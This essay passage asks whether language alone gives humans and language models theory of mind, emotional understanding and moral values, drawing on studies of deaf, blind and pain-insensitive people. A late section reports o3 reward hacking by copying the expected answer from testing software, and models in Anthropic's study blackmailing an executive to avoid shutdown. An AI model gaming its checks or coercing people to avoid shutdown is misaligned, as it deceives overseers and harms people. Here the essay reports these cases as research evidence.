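Deaf children may simply need more time, and studies of Nicaraguan adults tested that possibility. One was *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), by Ann Senghas and Jennie Pyers, who also ran the experiment with the red wall. According to Scientific American, the task used a series of pictures instead of a spoken or signed story. In the pictures, two boys put a toy under a bed, and one moves it after the other leaves.

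The adults who had learned the earliest form of Nicaraguan Sign Language as children used few signs for mental states and failed the false-belief task, despite decades of dealing with other people. Pyers and Senghas followed their participants for two years, and those whose language developed during those years also got better at understanding false beliefs. This is stronger evidence than a single comparison between groups, because each person's earlier performance serves as a baseline. But something else, such as spending more time with younger signers, could have improved both their language and their understanding of false beliefs.

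Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, compared four adult homesigners with six adults from the first generation of Nicaraguan signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling. To avoid stories altogether, they had each person fall for a trick and then predict whether somebody else would fall for it too.

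In one trick, the participant chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies. Everyone chose the plate of four, tried to eat a cookie and discovered that all four were fake. The experimenter put the cookie back and brought in a member of the research team who pretended never to have seen the plates. The participant then predicted which plate this newcomer would choose, and earned a small payment for being right. Someone who understands that the newcomer will be fooled predicts the plate of four. The other trick used a matchbox with a key inside. The newcomer had to match the matchbox to one of several objects, and would naturally choose the candle or cigarettes rather than the padlock.

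| Group | Passed with cookies | Passed with matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Four homesigners | 0 | 0 |
| Six first-generation signers | 3 | 1 |
| Eight unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 | 3 |

The homesigners' mistakes were systematic. They predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies, as they themselves would have by then, and never the plate with one, so they had understood the game and remembered the trick. They also did as well as the other groups on three related tasks: saying what a person opposite them could see, working out how an object looked from that person's side, and remembering what a photograph showed after the scene had changed. The photograph task closely resembles the false-belief task, because a photograph, like a belief, can be out of date.

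With only four homesigners, chance is a real possibility. Seven of the 18 participants passed the cookie task. If four people are picked at random from the 18, the probability that all four come from the 11 who failed is:

(11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / (18 × 17 × 16 × 15) ≈ 0.11

A result this extreme would therefore occur about one time in nine even if homesigners were no different from the others.

The Spanish speakers' results are harder to explain. They had spoken a full language all their lives, and half of them still failed the cookie task. It is hard to believe that four working adults didn't know people can be mistaken, so the task must be difficult for some other reason, perhaps related to schooling. This supports Begby's main objection, which is that researchers should weigh scores on false-belief tasks against what people do in everyday life, where late learners and homesigners handle social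 situations that plainly require understanding others. Gagne and Coppola themselves describe the homesigners as sociable, with no sign of social impairment.

Begby is right that the scores don't show a general inability to understand other people. But his objection doesn't explain why homesigners did as well as the Spanish speakers with photographs but worse with beliefs, or why deaf children who have signed from birth have no such trouble. The most reasonable reading is that language helps people reason explicitly about a belief they know to be false, which much of daily life may not require.

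### What language might supply

Psychologists have proposed three accounts of how language helps children understand what other people believe. One emphasises sentences such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket", which can be true even if the part after "that" is false. Mastering these sentences gives a child a way to hold a false statement in mind and attribute it to someone. Another account emphasises words such as "think" and "know", which draw attention to states that nobody can see. The third emphasises conversation, in which people constantly discover that others know different things. Even "Where are my keys?" shows that the speaker wants something and doesn't know where it is.

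Studies of deaf children with delayed language give some support to the first two. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, a child's vocabulary and understanding of "thinks that" sentences both predicted success on false-belief tasks, even those designed to need as little language as possible. In Nicaragua, the first generation of signers had conversed since childhood but had few signs for mental states, and they did badly on false-belief tasks. So conversation without words for thoughts doesn't seem to be enough, though people who lack those words may not talk much about thoughts.

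Other evidence supports conversation as the explanation. Peterson and Siegal's late signers did worse than the other deaf children, although teachers rated the groups' language about equally. Richardson and colleagues cite research linking deaf children's understanding of minds to how richly their mothers talk about mental states, even after accounting for the children's own language skills. The toddlers in the looking experiment were also too young to have mastered sentences such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket".

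In Estonia, Meristo and other colleagues tested deaf children who had all signed from birth. Eleven attended schools that taught in both sign and speech, and 13 attended schools that used only speech and lip-reading. The children at the signing schools did as well as hearing children on a range of tasks about mental states, and those at the speech-only schools did worse. Both groups had presumably learned the same signs and sentence forms at home, so the gap probably came from how much they could talk with teachers and classmates. However, the children at the speech-only schools were about a year younger, and some of the tasks were much harder than the one about Sally's marble.

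The three accounts are difficult to separate because children normally encounter the words, the grammar and conversation together, as when someone tells them "Daddy thinks it's raining". The Estonian results suggest that knowing the words and the grammar isn't enough, at least for the harder tasks.

### What blind people know about someone else's view

People born blind usually have ordinary language but have never formed a belief by seeing something, so they are a good test of two theories of how people understand other minds. One theory is that people simulate other minds by imagining themselves in the other person's place and drawing on similar experiences of their own. If so, a person born blind should have only a patchy understanding of what it is to learn something by seeing it. The other theory is that people use an intuitive theory of minds, a set of causal connections between what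 people perceive, believe, want and do. A blind child can build one from what sighted people say and do.

Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, compared these theories by scanning 13 sighted adults and nine adults blind from birth. The participants listened to short stories in which a character came to believe something, either by seeing evidence, such as a friend's worried face, or by hearing it, such as the friend's worried voice. The news was sometimes good and sometimes bad.

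An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases* (Pascual-Leone, Bedny and Saxe, 2009), had found that brain areas for thinking about minds responded equally strongly to stories about seeing and about hearing, in both blind and sighted people. But if half of an area responds more to seeing and the other half more to hearing, averaging over the whole area can hide the difference. In 2014 the researchers therefore compared the pattern of activity across each area.

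In both blind and sighted people, the pattern of activity in the right temporoparietal junction differed between stories about seeing and stories about hearing, but not between stories with good news and stories with bad news. So blind people seem to keep track of how another person found something out, even when that person used a sense they have never had. The different wording of the seeing and hearing stories is unlikely to explain the result alone, because the good-news and bad-news stories also used different words and produced no detectable difference.

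The result counts against the simplest form of simulation, though a blind person could still simulate by substituting hearing or touch for sight. It shows that blind and sighted people both distinguish seeing from hearing, but not that they think of seeing in the same way.

The evidence about blind children is mixed. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave false-belief tasks to 60 sighted, 33 legally blind and 23 totally blind children aged 7 to 10. The totally blind children scored significantly lower than the sighted ones, and the size of the gap depended on verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found no delay on suitable verbal tasks, but many of its participants were older, so it could have missed an early delay. Blind children miss faces, gestures and much of what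 other people are looking at. Language may make up for this, but perhaps only after some years.

### Is text enough?

Early language appears to matter greatly for people's understanding of false beliefs. Deaf people who learned language late grew up among other people, and their difficulties show that this experience is not enough without language. Hearing children who pass the false-belief task have had both, so their success leaves open whether text is enough for a model, which has language but has not lived among people.

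Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* whether exposure to text could explain people's understanding of beliefs. They wrote 12 new stories so that the model they tested could not have read them. In one, Sean puts his book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket, either while Sean watches or while he is in the kitchen. The last sentence stops just before the location, as in "Sean thinks the book is in the". They varied the wording and order to make 192 passages.

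The researchers took the probabilities that a version of GPT-3 gave to the two places and computed:

log-odds = log p(box) − log p(basket)

If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1. The log-odds are positive if the model gives a higher probability to the place where Sean left the book than to the place where the book is now, and negative if it gives a lower one. A model that takes Sean's belief into account should give higher log-odds when he was in the kitchen.

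GPT-3 gave the right place the higher probability in 74.5% of passages, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.7% for people. Whether Sean had seen the move also affected people's answers in a way that GPT-3's probabilities couldn't predict. Trott and colleagues concluded that learning from language may explain part of people's ability but not all of it, since GPT-3 was trained on more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime.

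The gap between people and GPT-3 depends on which participants are included. The researchers recruited 1,156 people online and kept 613, excluding most of the others for failing questions about where the object was at the start and end of the story. When the excluded people are included, those who named one of the two places were 73.1% accurate, slightly below GPT-3. Leaving out inattentive people is reasonable, but GPT-3 also got at least one of the questions about the object's location wrong on 14% of items.

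Even if the gap is real, this model's shortfall doesn't show that text is insufficient. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 41 open-weight models. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew, and average accuracy was 56.4%. The best, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, matched GPT-3's 74.5%. But these models were small by 2026 standards, and accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The results therefore can't establish a limit for larger models.

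The new study also found that people and models were both more likely to treat a character as mistaken after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". This bias makes sense, because a speaker who is sure that John is right would often say "knows". It was about as strong in people as in the models, so people could have picked it up from how others use "thinks". But what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models.

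### The transparent bag

Larger models soon did better on standard versions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, for which an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

The same survey describes a well-known objection by the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In a common version of the task, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original version, but with the transparent bag it often still gave "chocolate" as the character's belief. It seems to have matched the story to a familiar kind and given the usual answer.

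This failure is partly about seeing, because the model had to take into account that people can see through transparent plastic. Kelli, the blind girl, had grasped this kind of fact about obstacles by the age of three. The words "transparent" and "see" appear together in plenty of text, so the information was almost certainly available to GPT-3.5, but it didn't apply it when the rest of the story suggested a different answer.

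Later tests were harder. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, which generated stories by varying who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things. Accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researchers searched for stories that the models would get wrong, so these figures are not averages over ordinary stories. Such a search would presumably find stories that confuse people too. The paper also cites a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues, which found that adults sometimes fail reworded versions of theory-of-mind tests. Rewording is a fair way to test how a model reaches its answers, but a failure shows a difference between models and people only if people have taken the same test.

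Another objection is that a model may know what someone believes without using that knowledge to predict what they will do. It might answer correctly that Sean thinks the book is in the box, and then predict that he will walk to the basket. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues describe a gap of this kind between inferring mental states and applying them.

GPT-3's results in the original study by Trott and colleagues fit this only in part. GPT-3 tended to favour the object's true location when the last sentence described what Sean did, and the old location when it described what he thought. But whether Sean had watched the move made more difference for sentences about his actions than for sentences about his thoughts. GPT-3 did use what Sean knew to predict his behaviour, though a general preference for the true location sometimes outweighed it.

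### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Models now solve the standard task, and Sahin and colleagues investigated how. They worked mainly with a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. It has 1,920 attention heads, small components that each carry information from earlier words to the current one. The researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice saw an object move. They ran the model on both stories, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far the answer shifted. They repeated this for every other head.

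Two largely separate groups of attention heads contributed most to the model's answers. Heads in the later-middle layers signalled whether Alice's belief still matched reality. Heads closer to the output then looked up either the old location or the new one. When two stories differed in both Alice's knowledge and the answer, the sum of the two groups' separate effects predicted their combined effect with a correlation of 0.98.

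The researchers next replaced Alice's belief with a photograph taken before the object moved, and then with computer code. In the programming language Python, "b = a.copy()" gives b its own copy of a list. If the program then changes a, b keeps the old contents, just as the photograph still shows the object in its old place. After "b = a", both names refer to the same list, so changing a also changes b. Much the same heads handled all three cases. Their effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with those in the photograph stories and at 0.87 with those in the code.

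To check that the heads were doing the same job, the researchers measured how the outputs of 22 of them differed between outdated and current photographs, then added this difference to the model's numbers while it processed stories about beliefs. This pushed its answers towards the other location slightly more than a difference measured on beliefs did. A difference measured on the code worked about three-quarters as well.

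People seem to treat beliefs and photographs less alike than language models do. The right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and the homesigners could handle the photographs but struggled with the beliefs. So a model can pass the false-belief task largely by a general method for tracking outdated information, which it could have learned from any text in which one thing records another. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also does something specific to beliefs. Even the general method depends on knowing which events a character could have noticed, and GPT-3.5 got this wrong when the bag was transparent.

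## Social categories, emotions and moral values

A person can know that their neighbours disapprove of lying, judge correctly that a particular half-truth counts as a lie, and tell it anyway without feeling guilty. Knowing what people value, applying that knowledge to a new case and being moved by it usually go together, so evidence of one is easy to mistake for evidence of all three. The same distinctions apply to emotions and prejudices. Someone may know that grief hurts but fail to notice that a colleague is grieving, or notice it and feel nothing.

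### Race without sight

Most people think of race as something they can see. In *Do Blind People See Race?*, the legal scholar Osagie Obasogie (2010) asked what race means to people who have never seen anyone. He interviewed 110 blind people, mainly by telephone, and analysed the answers of the 59 who had been totally blind since birth. He also interviewed some sighted people, most of whom expected race to matter less to blind people.

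The great majority of the blind participants defined race by skin colour and other visible features. One man said that colour was what came to mind, "even though I can't see." More than half guessed a person's race from their voice or accent, which they treated as a clue to what the person looked like, though some had learned from embarrassing mistakes not to rely on it. One participant could say only that "black" meant not white or Asian and that it involved differences in appearance. Marmor's blind students similarly knew how colour words relate to one another but couldn't connect them to colours.

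Participants remembered how they had learned this. One man said that after he had talked with a stranger, people would tell him the stranger's race and how to behave towards people of that race. A white woman remembered her mother washing the kitchen counter after a black babysitter had been there, and saying she did so because black people smell. The girl had now been told what to smell, and the next time the babysitter came, she sniffed the counter and took what she smelled as proof that her mother was right.

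Obasogie considers the objection that blind people merely repeat what sighted people say about race. He answers that what blind people had learned about race affected what they did and felt. One man described blind people at conventions who would find an excuse to touch the hair of someone they were attracted to, and lose interest if the person turned out to be black. Another described a blind friend who broke off a relationship when somebody told him the woman's race.

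A white participant named Gina had bought dresses that had belonged to a black woman who had died, and she felt strange wearing them. She was ashamed of the feeling, which she blamed on her upbringing. She recognized the prejudice and rejected it, but it still affected how she felt.

These are memories, some decades old, from people Obasogie found through personal contacts and online mailing lists. They show that a person can acquire racial prejudice without sight, but not how common this is. Obasogie also argues that sighted people find race visually obvious only because others have trained them to. He may be right, but interviews with blind people can't show how much sight contributes in sighted people.

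### The same lessons in text

If people can learn prejudice from talk, text should contain it too. *From Perils to Possibilities* (2024) uses the term "causal embedding hypothesis" for the idea that people can learn stereotypes from language whose statistics reflect them.

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan looked for such biases in word embeddings in 2017. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key. People tend to be faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. As *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) recounts, the embedding version reproduced the human biases that the original test measures. It replaces speed with the cosine between embeddings:

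association of a word = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Word | Cosine with pleasant words | Cosine with unpleasant words | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| daisy | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| moth | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| wasp | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.40. Dividing by the standard deviation of the four associations, about 0.24, gives an effect size of about 1.7. Caliskan and colleagues got 1.50 for flowers and insects, using embeddings learned from a huge collection of web pages. They got 1.41 for typical European American and African American names, with the European American names closer to the pleasant words.

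They also measured how strongly the names of 50 occupations were associated with women. The strength of association correlated at about 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. They concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", a line quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019).

The embeddings therefore held a harmless preference, a fact about employment and a racial prejudice, all as associations between words. The training procedure doesn't distinguish between them, because each helps to predict words. An association also doesn't show why two words appear together, since a racist rant and an essay condemning racism may both put a group's name near the same unpleasant words.

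In *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages* (2020), Lewis and Lupyan tested whether such associations in a language are related to what its speakers think. In many languages, "woman" occurs in contexts like those of "home" and "family", and "man" in contexts like those of "job" and "money". The researchers measured how strong this pattern was in each language and compared it with speakers' scores on the Implicit Association Test. Speakers of languages with stronger gender associations tended to have stronger associations themselves. An earlier version of the study, *Language use shapes cultural norms*, used scores from 663,709 people.

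The comparison is between 25 languages, so the large number of people is weaker evidence than it seems. Where few women have paid jobs, people will probably write about women at home and associate women with the home, even if the writing influences no one. Lupyan told Carnegie Mellon University that the results are correlational, though he thinks they suggest a causal influence because they persist under various controls. Lewis added that critics have questioned the test's reliability. Obasogie's interviews are better evidence that language can cause prejudice, since his participants described being taught, but the interviews concern race and involve far fewer people.

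### Emotions without faces or voices

People born blind have never seen red, but they have felt fear and other emotions, as have people born deaf. Each group, though, lacks one of the main ways to perceive other people's emotions.

Blind people can recognise some of these signs by touch. In *Early visual experience and the recognition of basic facial expressions*, early-blind people felt masks of faces and identified the expressions well above chance, and their pattern of results was very similar to that of sighted people. The researchers gave them no feedback, so they can't have learned the answers during the experiment. But people seldom feel one another's faces in everyday life, and *Social cognition in the blind brain* cites several studies in which blind children had trouble working out what others thought and felt.

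For *Embodied language of emotions*, Giraud, Marelli and Nava (2023) telephoned 126 Italians and asked where in the body they felt each of 15 emotions. The participants were 31 people blind from birth, 32 who had lost their sight later, 32 who could partly see and 31 who were sighted. The groups gave similar answers, with correlations above 0.79 between every pair.

The researchers then compared the answers with Italian word embeddings, to see whether people felt anger, for example, in the body parts whose names have embeddings close to that of "anger". The correlation was 0.38 for people blind from birth and 0.29 for sighted people. Giraud and colleagues conclude that blind people rely more on language to make sense of what they feel.

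That conclusion is shaky. The highest correlation, 0.40, was for people who could partly see. A second analysis, which accounted for the repeated use of the same emotions and body parts, found a reliable difference from sighted people only for those blind from birth. Even for them, the correlation was 0.38, so the embeddings account for about 14% of the variation in the answers. It's also hard to tell whether someone who locates love in the chest is reporting a sensation or repeating a figure of speech.

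Researchers can use brain imaging to study emotion without asking people to describe it. Lettieri, Handjaras and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract, modality-specific and experience-dependent coding of affect in the human brain*, scanned 50 Italians during a shortened version of the film *101 Dalmatians*. Eleven were blind from birth and listened to the soundtrack, and nine were deaf from birth and watched the film without sound. The other 30 could see and hear. Ten of them listened to the soundtrack, ten watched the silent version and ten watched the film with sound.

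A separate group of 62 people who could see and hear had reported their emotions from moment to moment by choosing from 15 labels, such as "joy" and "contempt". The researchers looked for parts of the brain where activity rose and fell with these reports. They found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, represented the different emotions regardless of which version of the film people got or which senses they had. An area towards the back of the temporal lobe similarly tracked how pleasant or unpleasant the film was. In other areas, the organisation of this activity depended more on whether people had grown up with sight and hearing than on whether they were watching or listening.

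The researchers' institute said in a press release that the brain's wiring produces emotional meaning even in people who can't see or can't hear (Medical Xpress, 2024). The experiment can't show that this wiring is independent of language, because the sound-only version had a narrator and the silent version had subtitles for the dialogue, noises and narration, so both told much the same story in words. The blind and deaf participants also didn't report what they felt, and the researchers relied on other people's reports, which agreed only modestly. Even for sadness in the complete film, two typical viewers both reported it in only about a quarter of the moments when at least one of them did.

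Language seems to matter more when people's expressions don't match their feelings. In *Language and Hidden Emotion Understanding in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Children* (2025), Intxaustegi, Serrat and colleagues told children aged 7 to 12 a story about a child who hides an emotion from her parents. Only the parent who hasn't seen what happened will be fooled. The 44 deaf and hard-of-hearing children, none of whom signed, did worse than the 59 hearing children. In both groups, children who used verbs such as "think" and "know" in their explanations did better.

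This fits the idea that children learn to reason about feelings partly by learning words for thoughts. However, a child could earn a point for explaining that the girl was lying, and the researchers also counted "lie" as a verb about thinking. The scoring therefore accounts for part of any link between such verbs and the full score.

### Pain that the observer has never felt

A few people are born unable to feel pain. They can still be sad or frightened, but they have never felt what other people call a "toothache". Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how well 12 of them understood other people's pain. None showed discomfort at pinpricks, strong pressure, or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

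*Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006) describes a questionnaire in which participants rated from 1 to 10 how painful various events would be, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients rated other people's pain no differently from a comparison group. They also judged pain from facial expressions much as the comparison group did.

The patients had trouble judging the pain in short videos of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar or a woman falling on a treadmill. The videos didn't show the injured people's faces or let viewers hear them cry out. The patients rated the pain lower on average and found the videos less upsetting, and their pain ratings varied more from one patient to another.

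So the patients knew what hurts, but underestimated pain when they had to judge it from the event alone. They may have learned how common pains compare by hearing people complain about dentists and mosquito bites. Probably nobody had told them how much a particular fall from a treadmill hurts, while other viewers could draw on their own falls. But the questionnaire used words and the other test used videos, so familiarity with the injuries may not fully explain the difference in results.

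The patients scored as high as the comparison group on a general empathy questionnaire, so it is unlikely that they simply cared less about people. Patients with higher empathy scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but there was no such link in the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues suggest that someone who has never felt pain needs a good deal of empathy to recognise it when there are few emotional cues.

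A 2009 brain-imaging study by Danziger and other colleagues supports this. According to *Walking a fine line*, the sight of someone in pain activated two areas involved in the unpleasantness of pain, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, in both the patients and other people. The Psychologist reports that empathy scores correlated with activity in areas for taking another person's perspective only in the patients. The patients may have used imagination to make up for what they couldn't draw from memory. The groups were small because the condition is so rare, and correlations between questionnaires and brain activity are unreliable in small groups.

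These patients give a good idea of where to look for gaps in a text-only model. Its training text contains many complaints about dentists, so correct ratings of dental pain would reveal little. A harder test would be to have it rate the pain of unusual accidents from descriptions that don't mention how the victim reacted.

### Accident or intention

Moral judgments often depend on what someone meant to do. *DHH Children's Understanding of Lies and Mistakes* (DHH means deaf and hard-of-hearing) explains that to tell a lie from a mistake, a listener has to work out whether the speaker knew the truth and whether they meant to deceive. A child who disapproves of lying may still condemn an innocent person after misjudging what that person knew. Since late language exposure delays children's understanding of false beliefs, it might also affect how they apply moral rules they already know.

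There is very little evidence on this. The most direct comes from Richardson and colleagues, who asked their 12 late signers and the children who had signed from birth questions about right and wrong. In the version with pictures, a character harmed someone by accident or on purpose, and the child judged the act good, bad or okay, usually with a thumb up, down or sideways. In the other version, the child was told a story in ASL and asked for predictions and explanations.

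| Moral questions | Late signers | Signed from birth |
|---|---|---|
| Story in ASL | 70% | 91% |
| Pictures | 74% | 73% |

The late signers did about equally well on both versions, which suggests that their trouble wasn't only with the language. The gap closed because the children who had signed from birth did much worse with pictures. A signed story seems to have helped those children reason about right and wrong, but not the late signers, despite their fluency in ASL.

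Richardson and colleagues divided the questions into types only after seeing the overall results. They found no reliable evidence that late exposure affected moral questions more than other questions about mental states. The scores also combine answers about accidents and deliberate harm, so they don't show whether late signers gave intention too little weight. There seems to be no comparable study of adult homesigners, who would be more informative to study.

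These findings don't measure moral feeling. A child who misjudges an accident in a story may be as kind as any other child, and as upset at hurting a friend. The adult homesigners in Nicaragua failed the false-belief tasks, but they were sociable and must have learned many of their community's rules by watching and taking part.

### How well models predict moral judgments

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was an early attempt to model moral judgment. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. It rated helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. People who checked its answers agreed with more than 90% of them. But members of the public soon found they could make it call terrible acts acceptable by adding a phrase such as "if it makes everyone happy".

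Delphi was trained directly on moral judgments. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, to rate how moral or immoral the behaviour was in 464 short scenarios from earlier psychological studies. Its ratings correlated with Americans' average ratings at 0.95. Some of the scenarios may have been in its training text. OpenAI had also trained it further on people's preferences among its answers, so some of the match may have come from that training rather than from predicting text.

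A correlation this high can also conceal disagreement. Suppose people rate four acts −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a scale from very immoral to very moral, and a model rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4. The correlation is 1, but the model's ratings differ from people's by 1.5 points on average. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues made this criticism in *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments* (2025), and found that ChatGPT's ratings tended to be more extreme than people's.

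Such tests also mostly use scenarios that nearly everyone agrees about. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Giuseppe Russo and colleagues collected 1,618 real dilemmas, each with judgments from many people. Models reproduced the spread of opinion well when people largely agreed, but much less well when people were divided. The models also relied on a narrower range of values than people did when explaining their judgments.

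Wording also affects the moral advice that models give. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung and colleagues gave people and models the same dilemmas in different wordings. The models tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. People were much less prone to this. The researchers traced the bias to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so it doesn't show that the text the models first learned from was lacking.

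A model can also give consistent answers about general principles and about particular cases, yet the two sets of answers may not match. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), José Luiz Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire on abstract values such as fairness and loyalty, then a set of concrete violations to judge. Each model was reasonably consistent within each test, but the values it rated as important didn't predict which violations it judged most harshly. The models failed to apply their stated values even though neither test gave them an incentive to depart from those values.

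How closely a model's answers match people's also depends on the people's culture. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70). GPT's training on English text from the web is the most likely reason, though OpenAI's additional training may have contributed.

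Hadi Mohammadi and colleagues reported in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) that older and smaller models' answers often did not correlate positively with moral attitudes in international surveys, while those of models such as GPT-4o clearly did, though some regions and topics remained difficult. As with the colours of fruit, some of the apparent limits of text were limits of small models. But even a large model can't learn the views of people who have written little and whom others have written little about.

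### From knowing our values to sharing them

It is tempting to reason that because a model predicts our moral judgments so well, it shares our values. The argument needs four steps:

1. The model's moral judgments match people's.
2. They match because the model knows what people value.
3. The model can apply this knowledge to cases it hasn't met.
4. A model that knows people's values and can apply them is moved by them.

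Saying that a model is "moved" by a value can mean that the value affects what the model does when nobody is asking about the value and something else favors a different action. This need not involve any feeling.

The models' moral judgments match people's, at least for common cases and for Americans, and this is good evidence of knowledge. Even if GPT-3.5 remembered some of the scenarios, it is hard to see how memory alone could produce sensible answers to the wide variety of moral questions people ask chatbots. Models have been less reliable at applying their knowledge, as shown by their trouble with wording and with questions that divide people, but larger models have kept improving, so this problem may not last.

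Knowing a value is not enough for holding it, however good a model becomes. Text contains the values of people who disagree with each other, and a capable model can predict what a saint would approve of and what a bigot would. If knowledge were enough, the model would hold both sets of values at once. Likewise, a historian can predict whom an inquisitor would have condemned without wanting to condemn anyone.

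Obasogie's participants did learn attitudes from talk, but they learned them as children, from parents whose approval they wanted and whose anger they feared. Gina's father was so upset to see her playing with a black boy at the beach that he slipped on the rocks and cut himself badly. The incident did more than inform her of what her father valued. The interviews show that talk can pass on attitudes to someone who already cares about the speaker, and a model that learns to predict text may not care about anyone.

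Developers do train models to behave well, and this may give some values influence over what the models do. Any evidence of that influence will be in how the models behave. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared behaviour with stated norms in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. It searched the testing software for the answer its own would be checked against, and submitted that. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour was in line with what the user wanted, its answer was no all ten times.

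People also cheat while knowing that they shouldn't, and we don't always conclude that they don't care about honesty. They may feel guilty, or cheat only when the stakes are high. So a single lapse by a model is weak evidence that a value has no influence on it. But METR's result does show that we can't infer o3's conduct from its answers, because its answers were faultless and it still cheated.

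o3 had trained on images as well as text, but the same gap appears in text-only models. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email, where each discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. DeepSeek-R1, which takes only text, blackmailed him in 79% of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so the figure says little about how often this would happen in ordinary use. It does show that a model can know a rule, recognise that the rule applies to what it is about to do, and break it.

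## What remains missing without the sense itself

Blind people know a great deal about the visible world, but they don't always use that knowledge as sighted people do, as when they sort fruit without considering its colour. So when they respond differently from sighted people, they may lack a fact, or they may know it but not think of it. Similarly, a language model that gives a poor answer about how something smells may lack the information, or may have it and not use it.

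### More touch, but a different idea of sight

Speed and colleagues asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience 100 things through each of six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body. The things were animals, musical instruments, foods, smelly things such as petrol, and things with a distinctive feel, such as sandpaper. The blind participants rated touch 3.35 on average, and the sighted participants rated it 2.74.

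The blind participants gave higher ratings for touch than sighted participants did for every kind of thing except animals. Only two of the 20 animals were common pets, and few people have touched some of the others, such as alligators. Blind people therefore seem to use touch to make up for missing sight where they can. The question was about "people" in general, so the blind participants may have been thinking partly of themselves or overestimated how much sighted people learn by touch.

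On average, the blind and sighted participants rated the 100 things as about equally visual, but they disagreed about which were the most visual. Their ratings correlated at 0.93 for touch and 0.94 for smell, but only 0.55 for sight. The blind participants rated satin and kerosene as more visual than the sighted participants did, and perfume as less visual. Speed and colleagues suggest that blind people may rate perfume lower because they know little about the design of perfume bottles.

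Careless or inconsistent answers can't explain the low correlation. The published reliability of the average ratings for sight was 0.87 for blind participants and 0.93 for sighted ones. If both groups had the same underlying opinions, their ratings should have correlated at about √(0.87 × 0.93), or 0.90. Blind people apparently know how much sight matters to sighted people in general, but have a less accurate idea of where it matters most.

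### Acting out a spoon

Ratings only show what people say when asked about a particular sense. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) let people choose what to express. They tested 30 early-blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers over video calls. Participants heard a word and had six seconds to convey it without speaking. The words named things people handle (such as a spoon), large objects (such as a bridge) and animals.

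The blind participants came up with a gesture for fewer of the animals and large objects than the sighted participants did, but the difference was not reliable for things people handle. They also chose different gestures. For "spoon", sighted people pretended to eat, while blind people curved their hands to show its hollow shape. Blind participants traced an object's outline in the air about a quarter as often as sighted participants.

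The blind participants traced fewer outlines than sighted participants even for things like spoons, whose shape they know well by touch, and the gap was at least as large there as for bridges and animals. So tracing fewer outlines doesn't mean they didn't know them. People draw in the air to show something to a viewer, and those who have never watched anyone do it may not think of it.

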